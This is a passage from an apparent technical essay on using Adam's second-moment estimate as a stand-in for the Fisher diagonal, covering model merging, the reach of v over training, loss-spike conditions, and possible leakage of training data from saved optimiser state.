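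Most applications use the empirical Fisher, a version that needs less compute and takes the gradient for the actual answer in the data (the next token, for a language model). *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that this version has known limitations in optimisation but worked better for merging models.

Kingma and Ba described v as an approximation to the Fisher diagonal when they introduced Adam, though Li and colleagues point out in *Fishers for Free?* that they gave no evidence for this. The two calculations differ in the order of their steps. The Fisher diagonal squares each example's gradient and then averages, whereas Adam averages over the batch and then squares, so gradients with opposite signs cancel:

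| | Gradient from example 1 | Gradient from example 2 | Squared, then averaged | Averaged, then squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 3 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Weight B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Fisher diagonal rates A as nine times as important as B, but this batch adds nothing to v for A.

Over many random batches, the cancellation does less harm. If half of all examples give A a gradient of 3 and the rest give −3, the averages of random two-example batches are 3, 0, 0 and −3 with equal probability. Their mean square is 4.5, exactly half of 9. More generally, for gradients with mean μ and variance σ² in batches of n examples:

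```
empirical Fisher = μ² + σ²
expected v       = μ² + σ²/n
```

When μ is zero, v is the Fisher diagonal divided by n, so both rank the weights in the same order. When training is still pushing a weight steadily in one direction, as with B, v exaggerates that weight's importance. Large batches make this worse: with μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and n = 1,024, v is about eleven times the Fisher value divided by n. If Adam used gradients from outputs sampled from the model's predictions instead of the real text, the mean gradient would always be zero and the problem would disappear.

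### Merging two models

Researchers often merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. Fisher merging, which *Model Merging* (2026) still presents as the standard example of merging by optimisation, gives more influence to the model that is more sensitive to a given weight:

```
w_j = (F_Aj·w_Aj + F_Bj·w_Bj) / (F_Aj + F_Bj)
```

| | Model A | F in A | Model B | F in B | Plain average | Fisher merge |
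|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Second weight | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The formula ½·F·δ² gives a shift of about 0.016 in each model's predictions under plain averaging, and shifts of 0.012 for A and 0.008 for B under the Fisher merge. The formula holds only for small changes, so Matena and Raffel merged only models trained from the same starting weights.

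Multiplying every F by the same constant leaves the merge unchanged, so v can replace F directly if both models trained with the same batch size. If A used batches of 32 and B used batches of 128, B's v would be about four times too small relative to A's, and B would have too little influence on the merge.

### Tests of v as a substitute

Li and colleagues took existing methods that use the Fisher diagonal and replaced it with v from the end of training, in six settings that cover five applications. They compared both versions with a baseline that needed neither the Fisher diagonal nor v.

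| Task | Measure | Fisher | v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | accuracy | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain average) |
| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers by another formula | accuracy | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain average) |
| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights | accuracy | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep in BERT | average score | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
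| Predicting which dataset to train on first | mean reciprocal rank | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 (largest first) |
| Learning ten image tasks in turn | accuracy | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no protection) |

The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a method always ranks the best dataset first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. The figures are for classification and regression datasets ranked within their own group. When the ranking covered all the datasets, the Fisher diagonal scored higher, 0.312 to 0.261.

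Overall, v did about as well as the Fisher diagonal, but some of the baselines are weak. The usual method for removing weights multiplies each squared weight by its Fisher value and deletes the weights with the lowest products. Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat, and the obvious alternative, deleting the smallest weights, needs no optimiser state either.

The large advantage of v in merging T5 models also depended on which checkpoints were merged. With each model's most accurate checkpoint instead of its last, v scored 55.1, below the Fisher diagonal's 59.0. The switch raised v's accuracy on one of the eight datasets, WikiQA, from 58.1% to 92.5%, but lowered its average on the other seven from 58.0% to 49.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that v had not yet averaged over enough steps at these earlier checkpoints.

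In the last setting, the model learns tasks one after another, and a penalty of (λ/2)·F·(change in the weight)² protects the weights that earlier tasks need. The paper's text reports that v did slightly better than the Fisher diagonal on all three image benchmarks, but its results table shows v slightly behind on all three. The scale of v matters because it sets the strength of the penalty. Without rescaling, accuracy on the ten tasks was 61.53%, no better than with no penalty. In a harder test on scrambled digits, where the model also had to work out which task an image came from, v scored 29.6%, well below both the Fisher diagonal (48.3%) and no penalty (46.7%). The penalty method is known to do poorly on tests of this kind.

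With a β2 of 0.95, as in many language models, v's accuracy on the ten tasks fell from 75.30% to 72.80%, still far above the baseline.

Computing the Fisher diagonal took about eight hours for the eight T5 models and 2.5 seconds for the image classifier, while loading v took less than a tenth of a second in both cases. For released models, access to data may matter more than the time saved. Computing the Fisher diagonal requires suitable examples, whereas a saved v reflects the developer's data, which outsiders may be unable to get.

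### Which fine-tuning changes mattered

Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, tried v on larger models. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, for maths, coding, knowledge, general instructions and precise instructions, and kept AdamW's final state. Before merging, they gave each weight a score:

```
score = (fine-tuned weight − original weight)² · v
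```

They kept the changes with the highest scores and reset the other weights to their original values. They then averaged the five models, weighting each value by √v.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighting by √v, no selection | 0.536 |
| Fisher merging | 0.541 |
| Plain average | 0.551 |
| Selection by score, then plain average | 0.560 |
| TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs | 0.565 |
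| Selection by score, then weighting by √v | 0.582 |

Weighting alone did worse than plain averaging, unlike in the T5 experiment, but it helped once selection had removed the less important changes. The gain also required choosing, for each model, what share of its changes to keep. With one fixed share for all five models, the method did no better than plain averaging.

The selection step is more relevant to explaining a model than the merge, because the researchers compared it with keeping the largest changes, which requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning. When they kept just 1 to 5% of the changes, selection with v scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher on a test of following instructions, so v clearly provided information here that the weights alone did not. Keeping 20% of the coding model's changes gave a higher coding score than keeping all of them (0.834 against 0.788).

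The two methods also kept changes in different parts of the network. When 40% of the changes were kept overall, selection with v discarded 99% of the changes to the first layer's query weights, which help determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Selection by size discarded about 70% of them. In the fifth layer's value weights, which determine what the heads copy, v discarded 18% and size discarded 58%. Adam's update rule may explain part of this difference. Because it divides by √v, a weight with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients, so a large change does not necessarily have a large effect.

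The five models had similar patterns in v despite their different training data, and the patterns were almost identical in models trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. Much of v may therefore reflect the network and its original weights rather than the fine-tuning examples. It probably contains some information about the data, since v helped predict which dataset to train on first, but these results give little reason to think that anyone could identify an unknown dataset from it.

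A developer does not need to publish v in full for this kind of analysis. Mahdavinia and colleagues also tried storing only the row and column sums of each matrix in v, then estimating each entry as its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with 8,192. The model merged using these estimates still scored 0.571.

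### How far back v reaches

The time constant of v is the number of steps k after which 1/e, or about 37%, of a gradient's contribution remains:

```
β2^k = 1/e   →   k = −1/ln(β2) ≈ 1/(1 − β2)

β2 = 0.95:    k = 1/0.0513   ≈ 19.5
β2 = 0.999:   k = 1/0.0010005 ≈ 999.5
```

The 10,000 steps that Li and colleagues give for 0.999 would require a β2 of 0.9999.

Biderman and colleagues used a β2 of 0.95 for Pythia. The table shows this in tokens and as a share of the 143,000 training steps, with 0.999 for comparison.

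| | β2 = 0.95 (Pythia) | β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Tokens in that time | 42 million | 2.1 billion |
| Share of the run | 0.014% | 0.7% |
| Steps that make up 99% of v's weighting | 90 | about 4,600 |
| Tokens in that time | 189 million | 9.7 billion |
| Share of the run | 0.06% | 3.2% |

With a decay rate of 0.95, an ordinary gradient's contribution to the running average of squared gradients falls below the precision of a 32-bit number within about 300 steps. A gradient 100 times larger counts 10,000 times as much after squaring, but this extends its influence by only about 180 steps.

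Early batches therefore affected Pythia's final v only by shaping the later weights, which anyone can download. The final v can show which weights the loss was sensitive to at the end of training, when the weights were hardly moving because the learning rate was low. It cannot show when the model learned to write "she" after "nurse", or whether the relevant weights had large gradients at step 2,000. The average m covers an even shorter period, about ten steps with a β1 of 0.9. To follow sensitivity through training, a researcher would need v saved at many checkpoints, or would have to compute the Fisher diagonal at each one.

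The period v covers depends on the batch size as well as on β2, so it has to be calculated separately for each run. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) therefore measures v's half-life in tokens, which is about 28 million for Pythia. It found that keeping this half-life fixed when the batch size changes works better than keeping β2 fixed. With batches a quarter of the size, Pythia would need a β2 of about 0.987 to keep the same half-life. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) recommends a β2 of 0.95 for short runs with large batches. For long runs, it recommends values up to 0.9995, which corresponds to a time constant of 2,000 steps.

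### Signs of an approaching loss spike

Training loss sometimes jumps suddenly and then recovers. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the sharpness exceeds 2, as explained earlier, but Adam also divides each step by √v. The relevant quantity is therefore the curvature after this division, which *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) calls preconditioned sharpness. For a single weight with sharpness s, the condition that Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive comes to:

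```
(1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · η·s/√v̂ < 2
```

With β1 = 0.9, training is stable while η·s/√v̂ stays below 38. In a test on the loss ½·w², whose sharpness s is 1 everywhere, the gradients shrank as w approached zero, and v shrank with them, so η/√v̂ rose. The loss spiked when this ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate η.

A brief violation causes only small oscillations. A spike needs a longer violation, which can happen because v responds slowly to changes in the gradients. v keeps falling while gradients grow, as long as their squares are smaller than v. Suppose √v is 0.01 and the gradient jumps to 0.05. With β2 = 0.999, the next step raises √v by only 1%, to 0.0101. With β2 = 0.95, √v rises to 0.0148, which shortens Adam's steps much sooner. Bai and colleagues' finding that lowering β2 reduced spikes is consistent with this.

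The experiment with ½·w² shows that Adam can cause loss spikes even when the loss surface doesn't become sharper. Sharpening as the loss falls is an earlier explanation for spikes, and it may still contribute in real networks. The derivation treats v as constant over short periods, which is a better approximation when β₂ is 0.999 than when it is 0.95. Bai and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in large transformers.

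An outside researcher cannot detect this kind of instability from the weights alone, since the same weights can be stable with one v and unstable with another. The researcher would also need v, the learning rate and some training batches to measure the curvature. According to the same study, the curvature in the direction of the gradient predicts spikes better than the largest curvature in any direction. With β2 = 0.95, v retains almost nothing from 100 steps earlier, so states saved every 1,000 steps would usually miss the steps leading up to a spike. A final state saved at a low learning rate contains even less information about earlier spikes.

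### Optimisers that keep no v

Muon stores only momentum for most of the network, so none of these methods works on the hidden layers without further computation. Squaring the momentum is a poor substitute for v because momentum averages gradients with their signs, so a weight that receives a gradient of 3 from one batch and −3 from the next may seem unimportant. *AdamS* (2025) also doesn't store v, and it nearly matched AdamW in a test with a 13-billion-weight model and about a billion tokens.

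Researchers can recover part of what is missing by computing the Fisher diagonal from the released weights. According to Li and colleagues, this usually takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. It requires suitable text, though, and the result may differ from one based on the developer's data. A developer who trained with Muon could compute the squared gradients on training batches after the run and publish them with the weights. This would not help anyone study spikes in a Muon run, because those depend on how Muon rescales the gradients.

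### Whether optimiser state leaks training data

No published study appears to have tested whether a saved m or v exposes training data. These files may still be unsafe to release, because closely related information can leak.

The closest evidence concerns updates sent during federated learning, in which several users train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. *TIGER* (2026) notes that gradients and updates can contain substantial information about the training examples that produced them. *Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* describes a method that recovers images and labels from the updates of Adam and similar optimisers. In *MineGrad* (2026), an attacker recovered every token of 16-token texts from a single Adam update that started with m and v at zero. For 32-token texts, the attacker recovered 78% of the tokens, almost the same as with plain gradient descent.

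These attacks apply most directly to a state saved very early in fine-tuning. After one step with β1 = 0.9, m is exactly a tenth of the batch's gradient, so an attacker can multiply it by ten to recover the gradient and attack that. Later states combine gradients from many batches. At the end of a Pythia run, the ten or so steps that dominate m cover about 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which should make individual texts much harder to recover. Fine-tuning on private documents in batches of eight would mix only about 80 examples.

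The input embeddings leak information more simply. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, as Pythia does, a token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the batch. After fine-tuning with a fresh optimiser, a row of zeros in v therefore normally means that the token never appeared, and the other rows give the dataset's vocabulary. Checking which rows of the weights changed during fine-tuning would reveal much the same, but v reveals it without the earlier weights.

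In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) studied how the choice of optimiser affects leakage of training data from the final weights. They reconstructed training images from small classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. In their main tests, Muon leaked most and Adam least, although plain gradient descent matched or exceeded Muon in some settings. The attacker never had access to m or v, so Adam's low leakage doesn't show that its saved averages are safe.

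Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the result, offers some protection. It adds noise to the gradients before Adam averages them. If the privacy guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, it also covers m and v, because Adam computes both from those gradients alone, but it doesn't cover them if it assumes the developer will publish only the final weights. Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025) note in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* that the noise undermines the performance of optimisers such as Adam. The noise also adds about the same amount to v for every weight, which makes v a worse guide to which weights matter.
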